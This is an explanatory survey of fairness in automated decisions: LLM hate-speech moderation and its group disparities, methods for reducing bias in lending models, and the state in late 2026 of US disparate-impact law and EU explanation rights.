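A score of 0.5 may mean different things in two systems, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons down a column. OpenAI's service scored hatred of Christians almost twice as high as hatred of "woke people", while Mistral's gave the two nearly the same score. OpenAI's pattern may be deliberate, since many rules protect religion but not political opinion. A platform that wanted to protect both equally would have to test the service to discover the difference.

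The general models also lacked a single threshold. When Fasching and Lelkes asked each for a score and a yes-or-no answer, the score at which "no" became "yes" depended on the group. The systems' scores differed most for slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people", where either a high or a low score could be wrong, depending on who wrote the sentence. When the slur was anti-Black, Claude gave such sentences at least 0.86 and OpenAI's service gave them at most 0.14.

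These versions are now old, and real posts are more varied than stock phrases. Clues about the writer can also change a model's verdict. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added either an explicit statement of the speaker's identity or dialect features to the text. Dialect features changed verdicts more often than explicit statements did, though larger models were more stable.

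### Asking the model to take sides

A prompt can also shift a model's standards. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models adopt personas from a collection of 200,000 short descriptions of invented people. Each model answered a 62-question political test in character, and the researchers then picked 400 politically extreme personas per model to classify posts.

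Llama 3.1 70B's overall accuracy hardly changed with its political persona. It classified 79 per cent of posts correctly with an authoritarian right-wing persona and 78 per cent with a libertarian left-wing one. But the left-wing personas had a false negative rate of 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the right-wing ones, and flagged more posts overall. The effect resembled a lower threshold for flagging posts, and it didn't show up in overall accuracy because the extra wrongful flags offset the extra correct ones.

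A further test used 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which annotators had labelled hateful. Llama 3.1 70B caught these shares:

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| **Liberals** | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| **Left-wingers** | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| **Right-wingers** | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| **Republicans** | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Personas on each side were stricter about attacks on their own side, so a general change of threshold cannot explain these results. The smaller Llama model did not show this pattern, and its left-wing personas caught more attacks on every group.

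These figures don't measure the political bias of an ordinary moderation system, because a platform is unlikely to tell its software to behave like an extreme partisan. Other work found smaller effects. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that personas did not strongly steer three models, which flagged too much harmless content whichever persona they had. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) treats the effects of personas on hate speech labels as evidence of shifting thresholds, and calls for matched tests before drawing conclusions about harm to particular groups. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) recommends that neutral arbiters oversee such systems, which would first require people with opposing views to agree on who is neutral.

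Another possible source of bias is safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) compared ordinary models with "uncensored" ones that have had very little safety training. The ordinary models classified 69.0 per cent of posts correctly, against 64.1 per cent for the uncensored ones, and were less influenced by political personas. In an earlier version, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) had reported 78.7 per cent for the ordinary models and called safety training a strong ideological anchor. In the final version, they more cautiously attribute the differences to the models as companies release them, not to safety training alone. Both kinds of model misread irony, performed unequally across targeted groups and were overconfident.

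### One sentence about seven groups

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck, a public collection of test sentences, for a new version of the substitution test, which changes only the group that a sentence names. HateCheck includes 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, that appear in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. They ran HateCheck through four models from Chinese companies in September 2026. All four averaged at least 95 per cent accuracy across hateful and harmless sentences.

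For each group, Wang and Song calculated:

excess error = the group's error rate − the other six groups' average error rate on the same templates

Three language models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. Their excess false negative rate for women, the miss rate for women minus the average for other groups, was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. A fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two sentences about women.

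The models also had to give a reason for each answer. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This kind of contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. A stated reason may not be what produced the answer. A reader could also defend some of these answers, since a remark about "women like you" might well come from a private quarrel. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be read that way.

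All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck sentences, nearly ten times as many as expected by chance. Twenty-four of these sentences, such as "You are human garbage", abused individuals or people without protected status. The models flagged them as hate speech, although HateCheck's definition excludes such abuse.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of HateCheck's harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. Part of this gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups and which accounted for eight of the 13 wrongly flagged sentences about Black people. On templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost zero to nearly eight.

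A model can have different false positive rates for two groups even if it treats matching sentences about them in the same way, because the groups' test sets may contain different kinds of sentences. Suppose a model wrongly flags one in 50 ordinary harmless sentences and half of all reclaimed slurs, whichever group they concern. A group with 50 ordinary test sentences has a false positive rate of 2 per cent. A group with the same 50 sentences plus ten reclaimed slurs has a rate of 10 per cent.

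Better handling of reclaimed slurs would therefore narrow GLM's gap more than training it to react less to the word "Black". The wrongful flags would still hurt people on a real platform, and groups that reclaim slurs would lose more posts. The tests used short English sentences and no models from American companies, so they don't show how common either problem is elsewhere.

Telling the models that women are a protected group might reduce the missed sentences, so Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected trait, to the prompt. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither fall was statistically significant, although the data are compatible with a real improvement of up to about 4 points. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9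 to 6.7 points. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 sentences it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants.

### Moderation by written policy

A platform can put its entire policy in a language model's prompt, a method known as policy as prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt*, by Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025), contrasts this with training a classifier on annotators' labels, where relabelling old posts after a policy change was often impractical. With a language model, the platform can edit the prompt instead of retraining. A change like Meta's 2025 exception for insults about mental illness might take one added sentence.

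Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested the method on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, which they had labelled themselves. They gave models short definitions of each violation, then added the principles behind the policy and detailed rules with exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system.

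Only about 27 of those 1,000 posts broke a rule. Gemini caught roughly 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in the sample but missed 88 per cent of the violations. At Gemini's rate, a platform would wrongly flag about 15,000 of every million posts, which is too many for automatic deletion but might be acceptable for choosing which posts people review. Majumdar and colleagues did not compare error rates between groups, so a higher F1 score does not show that the method is fairer.

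A written policy makes one part of the decision, the rules, easier to inspect. If a platform published its prompt, an outsider could compare this month's rules with last month's and run both on the same posts to see whose would be removed. The labels on 100,000 posts would not show the rules so directly. But Palla and colleagues warn that changes to prompts are hard to track, and that even replacing paragraphs with bullet points can alter a model's decisions. A platform would therefore have to test its prompt's formatting as well as its rules.

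The model still interprets the policy. Majumdar and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated. Each model did not cite about half of the policy's 177 rules, perhaps partly because some did not apply. When the models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. Gemma often flagged a post as rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen left it up and cited an exception. The policy's text allowed both readings, so the decision depended on which model was used.

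The prompt does not set a numerical threshold. A platform can write "remove only clear violations", but the model determines what counts as clear. The platform could instead have the model report its confidence and send low-confidence cases to people. This would have worked badly with MiniMax in Wang and Song's tests, because the model reported at least 90 per cent confidence in 84 per cent of its mistakes.

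*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values. A prompt can record the result of a debate about whether a slur is acceptable, but people still have to hold the debate and hear from anyone who thinks the rule has failed them.

Language models can now write the rules too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a short human description of a subject, searches the web and organises what it finds into a moderation policy. In several subject areas, models performed about as well with these drafts as with sections written by experts. A platform that adopted such a draft could publish every rule, but its staff might have to work out afterwards why each one was there.

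## How far can disparities be reduced, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that a model treats groups unequally can change the data it learns from, its training objective, or the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of each. Changing the data works with any kind of model, but relabelling old cases takes subjective judgement. Changing the objective can give a better balance of accuracy and fairness, but only someone who controls the training can do it. Changing the threshold requires no retraining, so a company can do it with software it has bought. However, a new threshold can't add information that the scores lack.

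### Balancing the training data

Toxic comments often use words like "gay" as insults, so a moderation model can learn to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, proposed adding harmless examples containing the word until it no longer predicted toxicity. They took the extra text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless.

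Suppose a collection has 10,000 comments, of which 10 per cent are toxic. The word "gay" appears in 100 of them, and 60 of those are toxic. If the developer adds 500 harmless comments containing the word, the toxic share of comments with that word falls to 60 in 600, or 10 per cent. The model then has to use the rest of the comment to tell an attack from a harmless remark.

Balancing the training data helps only with the words on the developer's list, and writers can discuss gay people without using any of them. It also doesn't correct wrong labels, so it doesn't help people whose dialect annotators misread, as in Sap and colleagues' study. Encyclopedia text contains few friendly uses of slurs for a model to learn from. When Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial moderation services in 2024, the word "gay" still raised their scores on average.

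Balancing the training data may have a drawback too. If comments that mention gay people break the rules more often than other comments, as they did in Borkan and colleagues' collection, a model trained on balanced data may underestimate that risk and leave up more attacks.

Lenders can balance their records by giving some borrowers more weight than others:

weight = number expected if group and default were unrelated ÷ actual number

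The invented lender with 100 applicants from each group had 20 defaulters in group A and 30 in group B. If default were unrelated to group, each group would have 25. Each defaulter from group B therefore gets a weight of 25 ÷ 30, or 0.83, and each defaulter from group A gets 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25. After similar adjustments for people who repaid, both groups have a weighted default rate of 25 per cent. This correction is sensible if the records exaggerate group B's risk, but if the difference is real, the new model will underestimate risk in group B and overestimate it in group A.

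### Adding a penalty for disparity

Training normally reduces a model's prediction error. A developer can add a penalty, so that training reduces this total instead:

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. Suppose training could produce either of two models:

| | Error | Gap in approval rates | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
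| **First model** | 0.100 | 0.12 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| **Second model** | 0.104 | 0.06 | 0.104 | 0.110 |

Training would select the first model without a penalty, but the second with λ at 0.1. The second model halves the gap with a small increase in error. The developer needs data on borrowers' groups to calculate the gap during training, but the finished model can score applicants without data on their group.

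Samad and colleagues report a test of a related technique on mortgage models. Most of them work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, which ran the test itself. The technique reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13 per cent and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20 per cent, without a loss of accuracy. Results on one set of mortgages may not carry over to another lender.

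### Thresholds and profit

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calculates what different credit score thresholds would cost a hypothetical lender. It uses 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and the rates at which Asian, white, Hispanic and Black people with each score later fell at least 90 days behind on any account. The lender profits from anyone whose risk of falling that far behind is below 18 per cent, which corresponded to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans.

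| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximum profit** | Nothing | 100% |
| **Race-blind** | The threshold | 99.3% |
| **Equal opportunity** | Approval rate among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| **Equalized odds** | Approval rates among people who would repay and among people who would default | 80.2% |
| **Demographic parity** | Approval rate among everyone | 69.8% |

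With a single threshold, reliable Black applicants were much less likely to qualify than reliable white or Asian applicants. Equal opportunity removed this difference but reduced profit by 7.2 per cent, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Demographic parity reversed the difference, making reliable Black applicants more likely to qualify than other reliable applicants.

Equalized odds was expensive because credit scores predicted default less accurately for some groups. To equalize approval rates across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default, the lender has to make its decisions for every group as inaccurate as those for the group it predicts worst. It can do this by setting two thresholds for a group, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and approving people in between at random.

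Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in making the lender bear the losses from poor predictions, because the lender, unlike applicants, can invest in better data. The argument is persuasive where better data exist, but Blattner and Nelson's work suggests that better data would not close the whole accuracy gap.

The profit figures are now mainly of historical interest because they come from old scores and a simplified model of a lender that does not vary interest rates with risk. Setting thresholds by race would also expose a real lender to claims of disparate treatment.

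### The limit on any method

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that the decision rules with the best possible trade-offs between fairness and performance always apply a separate threshold to each group. The result covers any single fairness measure based on a group's average benefit or error rate, and assumes that the decision rule may differ between groups.

Demographic parity is the simplest case. Suppose a lender approves someone from group B with a 30 per cent risk of default and refuses someone from the same group with a 10 per cent risk. Swapping the two decisions raises the expected profit without changing the group's approval rate. The lender can keep swapping until everyone it approves in the group is safer than everyone it refuses, which is the same as using a risk threshold for the group.

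The limit is the same whether a developer changes the data, the training or the threshold. An auditor therefore needs only estimates of how risk is distributed within each group to measure how far any model falls short of it.

Wilms and Heitz also examined a model trained with an existing method to predict income from American census data, without access to the protected trait. A version with a smaller gap between groups made decisions that approximated a lower threshold for one group and a higher one for the other, apparently because the remaining inputs contained enough information about group membership. This is one example, but it suggests that leaving race out of a model may not prevent it from approximating separate thresholds by race. A law that forbids those thresholds would then need to specify whether such a model is acceptable.

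A poorly chosen measure can also make strange decisions look good. In a test with invented data, Wilms and Heitz counted a successful decision as a benefit to the person and an unsuccessful one as an equal harm. Most of the best trade-offs then involved refusing the people in one group who were *most* likely to succeed. This narrows the gap by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone in the other group.

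### Models that are equally accurate but unequally fair

Most lenders are probably some way from the theoretical limit, so they may be able to reduce a disparity at little or no cost. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of two groups. One model approves 400 people from group A and 320 from group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.80. Another approves 385 and 335, a ratio of 0.87. The second model replaces 15 borderline applicants from group A with 15 from group B. If the two sets of applicants are equally risky, the lender can expect the same number of defaults from either model.

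Such differences arise because training involves chance. A developer trains on a random part of the data, and many methods process it in a random order. Each run produces a slightly different model, and a developer who trains for accuracy alone has no reason to prefer the one with the smaller disparity.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Within a single combination of data and training method, the gap in favourable decisions between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five. Models trained with a limit on the gap had smaller disparities overall, but still varied considerably between runs.

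A lender can search for a less discriminatory algorithm by setting a minimum accuracy, training many models that meet it, and choosing the one with the smallest disparity. Chance in the test data probably made that disparity look a little smaller than it is, so the lender should measure it again on new applicants.

### When to stop searching

Critics of these searches object that a lender could go on forever, since the next model might always be fairer. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule based on this quantity:

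expected gain from another model = chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

If training another model has a 2 per cent chance of reducing the disparity, and the average reduction when it does is one percentage point, the expected reduction is 0.02 points. A lender that values a one-point reduction at $10,000 should train another model only if it costs less than $200.

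The lender doesn't know the true chance of improvement, but Hays and colleagues proved an upper limit for it. After *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, the limit is:

1 − [(*t* − 1) ÷ α + 1]^(−1 ÷ (*t* − 1))

Here α (alpha) is the risk of error the lender accepts, such as 0.05. After 100 models, the limit is 7.4 per cent. If the best model so far has a gap of 6 points, the next one can improve on it by at most 6 points, so the expected gain is at most 0.44 points. After 1,000 models, the expected gain is at most 0.06 points. The guarantee holds even if the lender decides when to stop by looking at the results.

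In the experiments, the true gain fell to hundredths of a percentage point per model after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. The stopping rule was conservative and usually stopped tens of models later than necessary. The extra training hardly mattered here because each model cost an average of $0.00004 to train. But each model was trained on a sample of only 3,000 records, while lenders may use millions. With more data, each model costs more to train and the models probably differ less from one another.

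The guarantee also covers only repeated runs of the same training process, so a different target or set of inputs might still produce a fairer model. Samad and colleagues recommend comparing different kinds of model before trying variations of one kind.

### Proving that a better model exists

In American employment cases, an applicant who alleges that a model discriminates usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but rarely has the data or computing power to train one. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using as few as seven small models to estimate what a large one could achieve.

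A claimant trains small models on a sample of the company's data and finds the lowest prediction error they can reach at each level of disparity. A formula called a scaling law then predicts how this trade-off changes with larger models and more data. If the company's model has a much larger disparity than the predicted best model with the same error, a fairer alternative probably exists.

The claimant does not need to see the company's model, but does need test data, a small part of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and its training set. The company would have to supply most of this. Cen and colleagues derived their formula for demographic parity and one measure of prediction error, and tested it only on artificial data. It is too early to treat such an estimate as proof about a real lender.

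### What lenders do

Lenders' own methods are often much simpler. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside specialists and regulators about American financial institutions. Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. These teams check models' inputs for protected traits and obvious proxies, then test the riskiest models for unequal outcomes.

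The main way to reduce a disparity was to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and compare the results. An invented example shows how this can fail:

| Model | AUC (accuracy of ranking) | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| **All inputs** | 0.800 | 0.82 |
| **Without age of oldest account** | 0.799 | 0.83 |
| **Without average age of accounts** | 0.799 | 0.83 |
| **Without either** | 0.795 | 0.89 |

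The two inputs contain much the same information, so the model can compensate for losing one by using the other. A lender that tests them separately would conclude that neither matters much. Models with hundreds of inputs have many such overlaps, and several interviewees said the method no longer works for them.

A few lenders search far more widely, training thousands of models with different designs and picking the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. One engineer had never seen two institutions run the search in quite the same way.

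Many lenders withhold demographic data from the people who build their models, for fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. At some, the builders are not even allowed to see the results of fairness tests. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it to stop them from working out applicants' race through repeated tests. These barriers may reduce the risk of a disparate treatment claim, but they make disparities harder to fix.

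Business executives decide how much performance a lender will give up for a fairer model, and they can reject such a model and accept the legal risk. Some lenders would accept no loss. One outside specialist said modellers had treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful, and described arguments over acceptable losses as a major source of frustration.

Another specialist pointed out that the same lenders might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it. The comparison isn't exact, since a model that starts out worse will also get worse with age. But if lenders can tolerate declines of that size, a loss in the sixth decimal place seems unlikely to threaten their business.

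Lenders did most of this work because they feared government examinations. Examiners can inspect a lender routinely, without a complaint, and a lawyer at one institution said that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than the risk of a lawsuit. This fear can also lead lenders to do only what examiners expect. One engineer said that lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also covers other traits. Some lenders put more effort into documenting why a disparity was justified than into reducing it.

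Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and the interviewees may have described their employers' efforts generously. The interviews also took place before the 2026 change in federal credit rules, so lenders may now do less.

### Can a fairness rule hurt the people it protects?

A loan helps a borrower's credit record only if she repays it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used this point to show how a rule meant to help a disadvantaged group could lower its credit scores. They modelled the expected effect of a loan like this:

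change in score = (chance of repaying × gain from repaying) − (chance of defaulting × loss from defaulting)

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Of 100 applicants from disadvantaged group B, 20 have a 5 per cent risk of default, 20 have a 12 per cent risk and 60 have a 60 per cent risk. As in the earlier threshold example, the bank earns $800 from each repaid loan and loses $7,200 on each default, so its own threshold is a 10 per cent risk of default.

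| Share of group B approved | Average change in score across the group | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** (the bank's choice) | +12.8 | $8,000 |
| **40%** | +22.4 | $4,800 |
| **60%** | +10.4 | −$75,200 |
| **80%** | −1.7 | −$155,200 |

Suppose a bank approves 80 per cent of group A and has to satisfy demographic parity. It could approve fewer people from group A or more from group B. If group B is a small enough part of its customers, raising group B's approval rate to nearly 80 per cent costs the bank less than lowering group A's. Group B's average credit score then falls, although it would have risen without a fairness rule.

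Equal opportunity can cause the same harm. For each rule, Liu and colleagues found cases where it helped and the other rule hurt. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's reliable payers than of the other group's, but a smaller share of its members overall.

The result is a reason to avoid excessive lending, but not to reject every fairness rule. In the table, raising approvals from 20 to 40 per cent costs the bank $3,200 and nearly doubles the improvement in scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could choose the approval rate that most improves the group's scores within a fixed limit on lost profit. To do so, it would need to predict how loans affect borrowers, which is harder than comparing approval rates.

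The danger is also smaller if the bank has underestimated the group's ability to repay. If the 60 people in the riskiest category really had a 12 per cent risk of default, approving 80 per cent of group B would raise its average score by 41.6 points. The model also leaves out any harm that a refusal does to a person's score. If refusals keep people's files thin and their future scores low, lending more looks better by comparison.

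Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, reply that a fairer policy can eventually benefit the lender too. A bank might expect to break even on an applicant with a 10 per cent risk of default. If it refuses her, her risk stays the same. If it approves her and she repays, her risk might fall to 8 per cent, and the bank would expect to earn $160 from her next loan. She has a 90 per cent chance of repaying, so approving her now is worth an expected $144 later.

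Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, when a lender gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy would leave both the lender and the worst-off group at least as well off on later loans, and at least one of them better off. Disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point must, on average, become less costly to the lender if they receive a loan than if they are refused. If the fairer policy also lowers approvals in the advantaged group, the gains from one group must outweigh the losses from the other. Simulations with the same 2003 credit data that Hardt and colleagues used supported the result.

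The proof compares costs only after borrowers' scores have changed. A lender would also have to count its losses on the first round of loans, and might never recover them if borrowers took their improved scores to a competitor.

Both models support lending somewhat beyond the bank's usual threshold, but neither shows how far a real bank could go, because that depends on how much actual loans help or harm borrowers. A lender can't work this out from its later gains either. Valdrighi and colleagues found that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can appear to improve when defaults make borrowers less creditworthy, because people who are almost certain to default are easy to classify.

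## What do laws require of lenders and platforms?

American law has given refused borrowers two main claims of discrimination, each based on a different idea of fairness. A lender that ignores race and sex has a good defence against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against a claim of disparate impact, which starts from unequal results. Until July 2026, federal regulations recognised both claims for all consumer credit. They now recognise disparate impact only for housing-related loans.

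### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a Supreme Court case about a company that required a school diploma or test scores for certain jobs. The requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they predicted performance. In 2013 the federal housing department, HUD, wrote the resulting test into its rules on housing discrimination. It has three steps:

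1. The claimant identifies a policy and shows that it burdens a protected group disproportionately.
2. The lender shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would meet that need.

The old federal commentary on credit gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the claimant proposes a limit on debt instead:

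| Policy | Men approved | Women approved | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults among the approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income of at least $40,000** | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 4% |
| **Debts below 40% of income** | 760 | 680 | 0.89 | 4% |

The ratio of 0.75 would probably satisfy the first step. The lender could answer that people with lower incomes default more often, and the claimant could reply that the debt limit controls defaults just as well.

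A violation of demographic parity therefore starts the inquiry but does not decide it. A lender may keep a large gap in approval rates if its policy predicts default and nobody can find a fairer policy that works as well. The third step is the legal basis for searching for less discriminatory algorithms. Equalized odds is not formally part of the test, although a claimant could use unequal error rates to challenge the lender's justification.

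In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a case about the Fair Housing Act, the Supreme Court said that a claimant must show that a policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists. Causation is fairly easy to show for a single income limit but much harder for a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

### The end of the "effects test"

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. From 1977 it stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed that statement. The regulation now states that the Act does not provide for an effects test. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

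The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders reserve loans for people who would otherwise struggle to get them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. These programs were the clearest example in American credit law of the view that lenders may correct for unjust starting points. Together, the two changes move federal law towards blindness, the view that lenders should ignore race whether using it would harm a group or help it.

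The Bureau bases its case mainly on the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other traits. The credit law has no phrase similar to "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act, which refers to the consequences of an action. The Supreme Court relied partly on that phrase in *Inclusive Communities* when it held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

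The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports. One from 1976 said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau replied that Congress voted on the Act, not on the reports. It also found past judgments of little help, because two appeals courts had accepted disparate impact in credit without analysing the text and two others had assumed it without deciding the question.

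The rule's critics read the same text the opposite way. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that *Griggs* itself used the words "on the basis of" approvingly when it described disparate impact. Critics also point out that the Act makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau answers that the provision could refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness.

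The Fair Housing Act's section on lending is harder for the Bureau to explain. It forbids lenders to discriminate because of race and other traits, in words much like those of the credit law and without any phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The Bureau attributes this to neighbouring provisions, especially an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. But it concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after the original section. The exemption is therefore evidence of what a later Congress assumed, which the Bureau gives little weight when critics cite such evidence about credit. The Bureau's position is strained but not contradictory, because an exemption Congress enacted is better evidence than its failure to change a law.

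The Bureau also argues that fear of liability could push lenders to balance their results by race, which might violate the Constitution. Commenters objected that the Bureau had given no example of a lender doing so. The concern has some basis, because anyone who picks a model for its adverse impact ratio has considered race. But the chosen model can still apply the same formula to everyone, as both policies in the overdraft example do.

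The Bureau says that disparate impact liability in automated lending could burden developers and make it harder to use AI to expand credit. It adds that intentional use of proxies remains illegal, but this offers little protection when a model learns a proxy that no one intended.

### What the courts have decided, and what remains

Courts, not agencies, ultimately decide what the Act means. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026)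 announced a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed on 29 October. Neither court is known to have ruled by early December 2026.

LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact claims remain available for mortgages and other loans secured by homes because the Bureau's rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its disparate impact regulation. Repeal would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, but it could make federal enforcement less likely. The Federal Trade Commission has already stopped bringing disparate impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

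Legal requirements for credit cards, car loans and personal loans now depend largely on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and Massachusetts used its own powers to reach the Earnest settlement. The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging New Jersey's new disparate impact rule in federal court, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

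Borrowers can still sue under the federal credit law, but to win on disparate impact they would have to persuade a court to reject the Bureau's reading. A lender using a model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 could therefore face federal liability for mortgage decisions, state liability for car loan decisions in New York, and perhaps neither for car loan decisions in a state with weaker law.

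### A reason for every refusal

The Bureau didn't change lenders' duty to explain refusals. An American lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to tell the applicant, and must either give the specific main reasons or explain how to ask for them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways to find the reasons behind a score. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each characteristic with the average for people who passed or only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the choice changes the answer:

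| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average of people who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age of oldest account** | 10 | 35 | 30 |
| **Share of card limits in use** | 20 | 38 | 45 |
| **Missed payments** | 50 | 52 | 53 |

The applicant lost most on the age of her accounts when compared with people who only just passed, and on card balances when compared with everyone, by 25 points in each case. A notice could give both reasons, but the advice about which to fix first would depend on the comparison used.

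The duty to give a specific reason for refusing credit serves fairness to the individual. The reason helps an applicant correct an error or improve her record, and it makes an arbitrary refusal harder to hide. The duty does little to reveal unequal treatment of groups, because each notice describes only one person. If a lender refuses twice as many women as men for having short credit histories, each woman it refuses can receive a truthful notice that doesn't show her the pattern.

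### When a score is already a decision

European law also gives individuals a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has extended it to companies that calculate scores for others. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sends lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused them a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

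The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau makes such a decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score worked and the bureau would not have to explain it.

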